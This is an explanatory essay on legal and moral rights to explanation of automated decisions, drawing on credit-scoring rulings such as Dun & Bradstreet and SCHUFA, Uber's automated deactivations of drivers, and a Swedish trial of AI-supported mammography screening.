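The judgment became final, but CK still learned nothing. As the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts, the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had added nothing since the judgment. CK then sued the city. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose:

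- the personal data it had used for each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court had reason to want a check because the information CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

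### Whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation

Before the CJEU ruled, lawyers disagreed about whether CK had a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71 of its preamble, which is not binding by itself. Article 22 lists human intervention and the right to contest, but not explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that people therefore had a right only to general information about how a system works. They based this in part on the fact that the GDPR also uses its wording about "logic" for what companies must tell people when collecting their data, before there is any decision to explain. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

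In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU compared translations of the GDPR and found that "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "important" in Polish. It treated these meanings as complementary. It reasoned that the information is meant to help people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result in the person's own case. Recital 71, which mentions an explanation, still isn't binding, but this no longer matters much because the court used it to interpret Article 15, which is binding.

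### What the explanation must contain

According to the CJEU, a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either. Complicated calculations don't excuse a company from this duty.

The printout of a million weights would therefore not meet the bank's legal duty, although Erasmus and colleagues would count it as an explanation. The one-line loan formula is harder to classify. The court objected to complex formulas because people can't understand them, but many applicants could understand this one if the bank added a sentence about the threshold.

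The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to how the score was produced. Dun & Bradstreet had described equal weighting alongside a favourable score, but the operator had apparently received an unfavourable one. The CJEU said that if the Vienna court confirmed this, the company would have to explain how it had reached the unfavourable score and why the two differed.

The court also suggested that the Vienna court could consider it enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the loan, a letter might read: "We used your income of €40,000, your debts of €10,000 and one missed payment. You scored 0 and needed 1. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 1." Such a letter would probably satisfy the ruling, though the court did not require one. The ruling's wording also leaves open whether the company should state a change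 that would reverse the decision or the effect of a smaller change, such as the half point added by another €10,000 of income.

A counterfactual can leave out a false entry in the applicant's file. The CJEU pointed out that people can still check their data under the general right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, whatever the company says about its logic.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation itself is true. The CJEU answered mainly by referring to her right to check her data. This leaves a gap in the ruling, because someone with an accurate file can still receive a false account of how the company used it. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that people must be able to understand which data the company used "and how they have been used". The quoted phrase is missing from the corresponding paragraph of the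 provisional English judgment, but the duty to explain the procedure implies it.

Two weeks later, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular about the ruling to the trade body for financial service providers. It warned that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough and that the explanation had to concern the individual case. It also said it could fine companies that failed to comply.

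### Trade secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it isn't generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, when it would compromise such a secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules this out, because access and secrecy have to be weighed case by case and a country can't decide the outcome in advance.

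A company that wants to withhold information from someone must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much that person will see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list. A judge could look at the bank's whole formula and then let the bank tell the applicant only that the missed payment lowered the score by one point. The judge could also check that this was true, which partly makes up for the applicant being unable to verify it. This helps the applicant less if the judge or official lacks the technical knowledge to find a mistake, as the Vienna court recognised when it appointed an expert.

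### When a score counts as a decision

Credit bureaus had another way to avoid explaining their scores. A bureau could say that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision, while the bank could say that it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the number. The CJEU addressed this in an earlier SCHUFA case, decided on 7 December 2023. It held that a bureau makes an automated decision by producing a score if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, only the bank would have had a duty to give people the information, which the bureau held and the bank did not.

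If a bureau calculates a loan score and the bank automatically refuses everyone who scores below a set cutoff, the bureau has made the decision for the purposes of Article 22. It is less clear who made the decision if a clerk at the bank considers the score along with an employer's letter and the applicant's long history as a customer.

The ruling left applicants with a problem of proof. In the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) asks how a rejected customer can show that the score was decisive without seeing how the bank made its decision.

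### The German judgments of October 2026

SCHUFA, a private company, says it holds data on about 68 million people. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, describes this as nearly the entire adult population. SCHUFA scores each person by comparing their data with groups of people who had similar data in the past.

Four people asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their credit scores. In 2023 it sent each of them a letter with their stored data and a table of the scores it had passed to companies over the previous twelve months. Schebitz (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that the tables already gave the probability that the person would pay and a risk rating for each type of data, but the claimants also wanted to know how the procedure worked. In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden largely ruled in their favour.

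SCHUFA won all four of its appeals (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25) on 21 October 2026, when the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that had gone against it. The court held that people can demand a deeper explanation only of a score that was decisive, and that the Dresden court had not properly established that each score was decisive.

But the written reasons also contain much that SCHUFA had opposed. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that if a score decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed those ratings against each other. It can't refuse simply by calling the method a secret. The judges also named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

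To make proof easier, the court ruled that when a refusal closely follows a score from SCHUFA, courts will presume that the score caused it. A refused loan applicant would need to show only the dates of SCHUFA's score transmission and the bank's letter, and would no longer need an internal memo from the bank.

The court in Dresden now has to examine the scores one by one. The claimants must also reword two requests that the Federal Court of Justice found too vague. It is still undecided whether the right to explanation covers the "base score", a percentage that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers. The judges doubted that it does, presumably because no bank or shop relies on that score.

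Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people can now question a score only after it has harmed them, so that a right to control one's own data becomes a way to limit damage. The text of Article 15 gives this objection some support, because it requires information about the logic "at least" for automated decisions and so doesn't rule out a wider duty. But people can still ask for their stored data before applying for a loan, and they don't need to know the weights to correct a false entry. The loss is greater for someone whose file is correct and who wants to know whether, say, opening another credit card would lower the score.

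Explanations by type of data can also be too broad to help people who have been refused. SCHUFA's "general data" include date of birth, gender and the number of addresses a person has used. Someone told that their general data rated poorly and counted heavily still doesn't know which of these was responsible, and the answer would matter a great deal in a discrimination claim.

A lower court had asked for more detail. In April 2025, a regional court in Bavaria ordered a credit bureau to state what the score would have been without each item of data, and awarded the claimant €3,000 in damages (LG Bayreuth, 2025). For the loan applicant, the score would have been 1 without the debt, 1 without the missed payment and −2 without the income. However, this method can miss reasons that overlap. If a bureau deducts a single point from anyone with a missed payment, a recent loan application or both,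 then for a person with both, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, and neither appears to have mattered.

### A simpler score and a new German rule

The scores in the four cases came from a method that SCHUFA has since begun to replace. The old method used more than 250 criteria for six industry-specific scores, according to slides by Blasek (2025). Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that SCHUFA introduced a new method with twelve criteria on 17 March 2026. This resembles what Rudin recommends. A score with twelve criteria can still be unclear, and by June vzbv was reporting on complaints about the new score's transparency.

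Germany also has a new rule on scoring, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. An earlier draft, which lapsed, would apparently have required bureaus to disclose the data they used, the weights of the most influential criteria, what the score meant and who had received it. The industry association Bitkom (2026) complained in February that a later draft still failed to create legal certainty, and objected especially to its complete ban on using address data. Unlike a duty to explain, such a ban stops an address from counting against people without relying on them to discover that it did.

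### Other duties to explain

Parliament dealt with section 37a together with the German law that implements the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) of the directive applies whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask for a review. Member states have had to apply these rules since 20 November 2026.

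Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions people make with a system's help. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness, but only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it may have little effect before then.

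In the United States, lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the specific, principal reasons, so a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But the official commentary doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

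| Rule | Who must explain | When | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The company that made the decision, including a bureau with a decisive score | The decision was solely automated and had serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The credit check involved automated processing | The assessment, with the logic, risks and effect of the processing |
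| AI Act, Article 86 | The operator | The decision relied on a high-risk system and had serious effects that the person considers harmful | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Regulation B | The lender | The lender refused credit, with or without a model | The specific, principal reasons |

If a bank clerk with real discretion refused the applicant after looking at the score, the applicant might have no claim to an explanation under the GDPR but would have one under the other three rules, including the AI Act's once it starts to apply.

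### Which methods would satisfy these duties

The US commentary describes two ways to find the principal reasons for a refusal based on a score. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. In one method, the average comes from people who only just passed, and in the other it comes from all applicants. This is the choice of reference that attribution methods leave open. Suppose the averages at the bank are as follows:

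| | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Debt | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Missed payments | −1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost the most points on missed payments (0.6), then income (0.5). Compared with all applicants, the applicant lost the most on income (1 point) and 0.5 on missed payments. A bank could therefore list either reason first and still follow the commentary.

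An attribution of this kind would also provide part of the explanation SCHUFA owes when its score is decisive, since it shows how much each type of data counted. A single counterfactual would not, because it doesn't cover the inputs it leaves unchanged, but it fits the CJEU's suggestion better. A bank that operates in both Europe and the United States might need both kinds of explanation, and its two letters could give different reasons. If the closest counterfactual was a higher income, the bank's European letter would mention only income, while its American letter might begin with the missed payment.

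Approximations such as LIME are riskier under the GDPR than these exact calculations, because a letter based on a poor approximation doesn't describe the procedure the bank actually applied. Mahale's experiment with circuits suggests a similar risk under the AI Act.

### The philosophical account closest to each rule

The CJEU's "procedure" comes closest to the mechanistic account, because the company must say which data it used and how it used them to reach a result. Unlike most mechanists, the court sets the level of detail by what the person can understand. Its suggestion that the company could explain how different data would have changed the result is close to Woodward's account. The German judgment is also mechanistic but less detailed, treating types of data as the parts. SCHUFA's scores have more in common with Salmon's statistical groups, since SCHUFA places each person among people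 with similar histories.

The Consumer Credit Directive requires nearly the same explanation as the GDPR, but lenders must also explain the risks of the processing, which is not part of explaining a refusal under any of the six accounts. Article 86 of the AI Act extends the mechanism to be explained from the model to the whole decision procedure, which includes the AI system and may include a clerk.

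Regulation B is closest to van Fraassen's account, because each of the commentary's methods explains a refusal by contrasting the applicant with a group of other applicants. It also avoids the objection that van Fraassen lets anything count as relevant. A lender that uses a scoring system can only give reasons that the system actually scored, so a bank can't cite an applicant's star sign unless its model uses it.

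None of these rules clearly requires a justification. Under the official guidelines that the CJEU cites, companies should find simple ways to describe the rationale behind a decision "or the criteria relied on". A bank can therefore describe the criteria without explaining why a missed payment should count so heavily.

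## Uber's automated deactivations and the moral grounds for explanation

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software shut drivers out of its app. A driver who loses an Uber account immediately stops earning through Uber, whereas a refused borrower keeps the income they had. Drivers who are shut out want to know why, but it is less clear why Uber owes them an explanation, or whether a perfect one would have been enough.

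### What the software did

The case concerns incidents in Europe between 2018 and 2022, when Uber's systems monitored people's driving and their passenger ratings. Sterling reports for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the signs of fraud included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete them. Suspected fraud or low ratings led to temporary deactivation, which became permanent if the low ratings persisted. The French regulator, CNIL, worked with the AP on the case and referred to "the complete absence of human intervention" in its notice, *Automated decisions* (2026).

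Uber disputes part of this, saying that suspensions were usually brief, that drivers could challenge them and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. It also says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes accounts closed for suspected fraud, and according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the AP has not published a total.

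*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, lists breaches of two GDPR articles. Article 22 covers fully automated decisions. Article 13 requires companies, when they collect people's data, to tell them about such decisions and the logic behind them. Uber could have complied with Article 13 by giving every new driver a clear notice, but it would still have breached Article 22. The fine therefore doesn't establish that each driver should have received an explanation after being deactivated.

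According to the AP, Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and there was still no final ruling in October. The fine is about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover; the maximum is 4%. It stems from a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers, which had already led to fines of €10 million and €290 million. The €10 million fine was partly for giving drivers guidance notes only in English (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber*, 2023).

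### What the Amsterdam courts ordered

Drivers were already suing Uber in Amsterdam before the AP's decision. ITV's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) describes the default judgment they won in February 2021. Uber did not appear in court and later said it hadn't known about the case.

Uber did defend a second case, about drivers who had received notices accusing them of fraud and telling them that Uber had deactivated their accounts. WageIndicator's summary of the appeal, *April 2023*, states that nobody contacted these drivers personally or heard their side. Uber argued that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this work was much more than symbolic. The court had no example of the team speaking to a driver before making a final decision.

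The court ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight "at an aggregate level". In a parallel case against the ride-hailing company Ola, it said that drivers must get enough information to understand the reasons for a decision. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), adds that trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. But Metikoš objects that the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions that were fully automated. If the team in Kraków had actually reviewed the cases, however hastily, the drivers would have lost their claim to this information.

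Six months later, a district court found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers. Uber had again described the human review and left out the automated part. ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the judge thought Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business model. The penalty, €4,000 a day, had reached €584,000.

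Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) notes that the court called Uber's explanation to a third driver clear and, for the time being, sufficient. Uber had told him that an automated rule used the number of cancelled rides that had earned him a cancellation fee, the number of rides he had performed, and the ratio of cancelled to performed rides over a certain period. He had collected a disproportionate number of cancellation fees in a short time, so the rule signalled possible fraud.

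### Explaining a rule and justifying a decision

Suppose another driver receives the same explanation, but had been waiting outside a station where roadworks blocked the pick-up point. Passengers couldn't find the car and cancelled. The data are correct and the rule worked as intended, but the driver did nothing wrong. The explanation identifies what triggered the rule, but it doesn't justify treating cancellation fees as evidence of fraud or stopping someone's income before talking to them.

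Huang and Grote use "justification" for the question of whether it is defensible to use a model at all, considering everyone it affects. The answer depends partly on how reliable the model is, which experts establish from its record, and partly on moral questions, including whether the model is fair and whether it measures the right thing. Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they use a substitute, as when a hospital system treats the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they are. Similarly, cancellation fees are a substitute for fraud, and passengers' ratings for good driving.

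A rule's overall accuracy can overstate how reliable its flags are. Suppose a platform has 100,000 drivers, of whom 1,000 cheat. Its rule catches 900 of the cheats and wrongly flags 1% of the honest drivers, which is 990 people. The rule is right about almost 99% of all drivers, yet more than half of the people it flags are honest. The platform could explain each decision accurately without revealing this error rate.

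The two tasks also place the burden of proof on different people. According to Huang and Grote, developers and operators must show that a model is reliable, whereas a person who contests a decision must find the error. A driver who has only an explanation therefore has the harder task, and has also lost their income.

### The argument from informed self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) gave an influential defence of a moral right to explanation. It is based on informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests to an institution and to pursue them under its rules. The argument has roughly these steps:

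1. People have a very important interest in informed self-advocacy.
2. They can't advocate for themselves without knowing an institution's rules and how it applied them in their case, so they need explanations.
3. An interest grounds a right if it is important enough and if protecting it doesn't cost others too much.
4. Institutions can provide these explanations at a reasonable cost.
5. People therefore have a right to them.

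The first premise covers both planning and objecting. A driver who knows that cancellation fees count against them can avoid the station, and one who has already lost their account can tell Uber about the roadworks. A Dutch class action about pay and ride allocation also concerns planning. The foundation that brought it claims, in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, that drivers can't tell how their behaviour affects their earnings.

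Drivers who don't know Uber's rules can't judge whether those rules are a reason to leave, and a sudden deactivation gives them no time to find other work. Both problems undercut a defense Uber might offer, that nobody has to drive for it, so people who dislike its rules can work elsewhere.

The second premise is convincing as long as "explanation" means telling the driver the rule, the figures and the dates. The driver doesn't need the code. An explanation is necessary but not sufficient, because the driver also needs someone at Uber who will listen and can restore the account.

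### Objections to a right to explanation

Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue, in Huang and Grote's summary, that such a right would require institutions to be far more transparent than people expect of service companies, public policy or even the best scientific practice. They conclude that defenders of the right must either change it radically or give it up. This is mainly an objection to the fourth premise.

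The objection is strong against a right to a full account of how a neural network calculates the probability of fraud, but weak against the explanation the Amsterdam court accepted, which described one rule and the counts it used. The demand for reasons is also familiar from employment law, since many countries require employers to tell employees why they are being dismissed. Uber's drivers have often lacked this protection because the company treated them as self-employed.

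Zerilli and colleagues (2019) make a related argument about double standards. People can't observe most of what their brains do when they make a decision, and the reasons they give afterwards may be wrong, but we accept those reasons anyway. It would be inconsistent to reject software because nobody can trace its inner workings, since a human manager's brain is at least as hard to trace.

This is a good argument against demanding every detail of a model's calculation, but it doesn't help Uber much. A manager who dismissed someone for "fraud" and refused to say what they had done would also be acting badly. Applying the same standard to software means Uber has to state its grounds and hear the driver's reply.

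There is also a case for asking more of software than of human managers in some respects. A badly chosen threshold affects every driver on the platform, not just the people one manager oversees. A company can also look up exactly which rule its software applied, but nobody can look up a manager's reasoning that way. If a company can easily give more accurate reasons, people's inability to do the same is a poor excuse for withholding them.

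Taylor's second objection, to the second premise, is that explanations generated from an algorithm may ignore the context or fail to identify what really made the difference. In the station example, Uber could truthfully say that the software would not have flagged the driver if he had charged ten fewer cancellation fees. But he charged so many because of the roadworks, and the software had no data on those. Huang and Grote reply that counterfactual explanations can, under certain conditions, identify what really made the difference. That is true of what made a difference to the software, but the driver would have to explain the roadworks.

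Grote and Paulo (2025) doubt that lay people have the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret such explanations. Their doubt seems wrong about the cancellation rule, which any driver could understand, but it could easily be right about a score that combines hundreds of signals.

### Other grounds for explanation

Some philosophers accept that explanations are owed but think self-advocacy can't be the whole reason. A driver who has found a better job and doesn't want to appeal or return has little use for an explanation as a means of self-advocacy. Yet many people would feel that Uber still owes the driver one after accusing them of fraud.

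Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) base the duty on consideration. On their view, people who make important decisions about others must take the relevant facts into account and decide for good reasons. Opaque systems are a problem because the decision-maker may not know what the decision was based on. This shifts attention from the driver's understanding to Uber's. By this standard, a simple model isn't enough, because Uber understood its cancellation rule but could still have applied it without considering the roadworks.

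Lazar (2024) argues that those who exercise power must be able to show members of the political community that they do so legitimately and have the authority to do so. The explanation is therefore owed to the public as well as to the driver. Huang and Grote discuss this requirement mainly in connection with public institutions, but Uber also makes rules for a large workforce, monitors compliance and punishes violations. A defender of Uber could say that a company needs no democratic mandate to choose its contractors. However, if power of this kind needs justifying when a state exercises it, a private owner should have to say why it is exempt.

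Dishaw (2025) argues that justifying a decision about someone requires giving the reasons for that particular decision, not only justifying the model as a whole. Showing that 95% of flagged drivers had cheated would not be enough, because it gives a reason to suspect people like a given driver without showing what that driver did. A critic could reply that all judgements from evidence depend on how reliable that kind of evidence usually is. But a driver can respond to a trip record that someone has checked much more easily than to a general pattern.

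Applied to a deactivated driver, the four grounds have different consequences:

| Ground | What the driver should receive | From whom | Interpretable model or accountable institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | The rule, the figures used and a way to object | Uber | Both: a rule that Uber can state, and someone who will hear the objection |
| Consideration (Grant, Behrends and Basl) | A decision that takes the driver's circumstances into account | Staff with the authority to decide | Mainly an institution, but its staff must understand the output well enough to weigh it |
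| Legitimate power (Lazar) | Published rules and evidence that Uber follows them | Uber, which also owes this to the public | Mainly an institution, with a model that outsiders can assess |
| Particular reasons (Dishaw) | The reasons for deactivating this driver | Whoever made the decision | An interpretable model if software decides alone |

The last row leaves Uber an alternative, in which a black box flags a driver and a member of staff then reads the trip records, asks the driver about them and writes down reasons for the decision. Those would be the actual reasons for the deactivation, even though they wouldn't explain why the software flagged the driver. The team in Kraków could have done this work if its review had been more than symbolic.

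### Whether explanations can do the work of legal reasons

Courts and public authorities give reasons all the time, which makes it natural to ask the same of software. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that this is a mistake. They identify four functions of giving reasons in law:

- It leads to better and fairer decisions, because people who will have to give reasons think more carefully.
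- It supports due process by helping those affected to challenge a decision.
- It respects the person affected as someone who can understand and criticise reasons. It also lets the decision-maker act as a rational agent.
- It strengthens the decision-maker's authority by making decisions easier to accept.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that the first three functions depend largely on a human decision-maker. Software doesn't slow down or worry about its reputation because it will have to produce an explanation. Lawyers also usually expect a reason to appeal to some broader rule or principle, which a list of influential inputs doesn't do. Explanations for individuals do serve the fourth function very well, but Wasserman Rozen and colleagues consider this dangerous, because a company could use a persuasive explanation to make people accept a bad decision. They conclude that a right to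 explanation might sometimes do people more harm than good.

One reply is that the software still depends on human choices. Somebody at Uber decided that cancellation fees would count and how many were too many. Anyone who expected to defend that threshold to drivers and judges would have a reason to choose it carefully. This reply is strongest for rules that people write. No one chooses the weights a network learns, although someone does choose to use the network and let it suspend accounts. Even then, expecting to defend a decision improves the general rule but doesn't make anyone look carefully at an individual driver's case.

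On due process, defenders of explanation can repeat the CJEU's point that people can't contest a decision effectively without the reasons for it. The explanation the third driver received supports this, because it stated a rule broader than the one decision and gave the driver something specific to dispute. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues can accept that an explanation is needed, but they would point out that a driver who gets one without a hearing has not received due process.

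The third point is harder to answer. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues note that reasons can express respect even where no appeal is possible, as in the judgments of a supreme court. An automatically generated message would hardly express respect by itself. A named employee who adopts the reasons, answers questions about them and can admit a mistake comes closer, but then the driver's reasons come from the employee rather than the automated system.

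According to these replies, explanation is valuable as part of a process in which people can change the result. Similarly, a March 2025 draft from the AP required human reviewers to have real authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when necessary. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that British law, by contrast, has generally allowed companies to automate significant decisions since February 2026 if they provide safeguards, with an exception for sensitive data such as health records. Where software may lawfully deactivate a driver by itself, the driver's only protection is the explanation and the review afterwards.

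Persuasive explanations are still dangerous, most of all for people who don't know what else they can ask for. In a survey that the AP published in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands didn't know they could ask for a person to step in on an automated decision about them, PPC Land reports. A driver among them who received a clear account of the cancellation rule might accept the deactivation without ever mentioning the roadworks.

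## Breast cancer screening with AI and whether a proven record can replace explanation

Between April 2021 and December 2022, four breast screening sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest score. Transpara uses deep learning, so no short formula can explain its scores. If it still improves screening, evidence of that may be more useful to patients than an explanation.

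### The results of the trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

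| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (women called back who had no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
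| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial met its goal. The trial showed that screening with AI is not much worse by this measure, but it did not show that AI lowers the rate of interval cancers.

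The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity includes every cancer found at screening, even those that would never have harmed the woman. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining cancers might have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused symptoms. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

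### What the radiologists saw and the women knew

The radiologists saw a risk score from 1 to 10 for each examination. When the score was 8 to 10, as it was in about 30% of examinations, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. In one example, the AI circled a small mass with spiky edges that proved to be a 5-millimetre cancer.

A mark shows where the AI found something suspicious, but not why. Radiologists could still use it, because they could look at the circled tissue themselves. They had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), an interim report on the first 80,000 women, reports 490 examinations in this category. The radiologists called back 189 of these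 women, 136 of whom had cancer, and cleared the other 301.

The score was instead meant to change the radiologists' decisions, without giving them a reason they could examine. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms if they knew the risk was low, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high. They describe this as taking advantage of the bias that AI introduces. They also warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely on the AI too much over time.

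The women learned about the study from their invitation letters and text messages, which linked to a website about it. They could opt out at the visit, and 172 of 106,106 did. The ethics authority waived written consent. Nobody told the women which group they were in, so they couldn't know whether the AI had scored their images. That is normal in a trial, but it means the results don't show how women would react to getting an explanation or to not getting one.

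### The case for reliability

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that requiring explanations from medical AI can harm patients if it leads hospitals to use less accurate systems. In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) summarise his argument that medicine often succeeds by relying on tested associations without a good causal model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed this theory was wrong.

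London argues that hospitals should use even an accurate system only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it, and should keep checking it. On this view, the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk was accurate but unsuitable for deciding whom to treat first. This is a fair assessment, but a model that people can read still has an advantage, because its developers can see and adjust the weight it gives to asthma.

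The Swedish trial provides the kind of evidence London asks for, and it supports the view that a hospital can have good grounds for using an AI it can't explain. The researchers didn't test an explainable system, so the trial doesn't support the further premise that one would do worse.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a related position, computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor can justifiably believe an algorithm's results if there is external evidence that the algorithm is reliable. They add that post-hoc explanations don't remove the need for such evidence. If a second program produces a heatmap to show what the first one used, the doctor needs a reason to believe the heatmap, and the second program may be just as opaque.

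This is a good objection to accepting heatmaps on trust. It applies less to models simple enough to need no second program, and it doesn't count against the marks in the Swedish trial. A radiologist who sees a mass inside the circle has a reason to call the woman back, whether or not the circle accurately reflects the AI's calculation.

Durán and Jongsma also hold that reliability is necessary but not sufficient to justify acting on a result, because doctors still have to consider what is desirable for the patient. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that in medicine it isn't always easy to separate what to believe from what to do. The cutoff for a second reading is an example, because whether a score of 9 is low enough for a single radiologist depends partly on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

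### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Developers update AI software after its trial, whereas a drug keeps the same chemical composition. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of the AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a January 2026 study of Norwegian screening data, compared it with version 2.1 and found that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. The update seems to be an improvement, but the trial tested the older version.

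Lithium also works whether or not the doctor has a theory of how it works, while a risk score affects the patient only through the radiologist who reads it. The trial therefore measured how well radiologists and the AI do together. An accurate model doesn't guarantee an accurate team. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

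### This patient, another hospital and a choice of treatment

A good record is little help in judging whether a particular result is wrong. In the AI group, about 30% of the women whom radiologists called back had cancer, and about one in 630 of those who got a clear result had an interval cancer, but a woman can't tell from these figures whether she is one of them. She might not be able to tell from an explanation of the score either, and if she has been called back, further imaging or a biopsy is a much better check.

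It would often help more to know what the AI left out. It analyses images, so it can't take account of a lump a woman has felt. In the interim report, radiologists called back 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, and 114 of these recalls were based on symptoms the women reported. To correct for this, the radiologists needed to know only that the AI had no information about symptoms, not how it worked.

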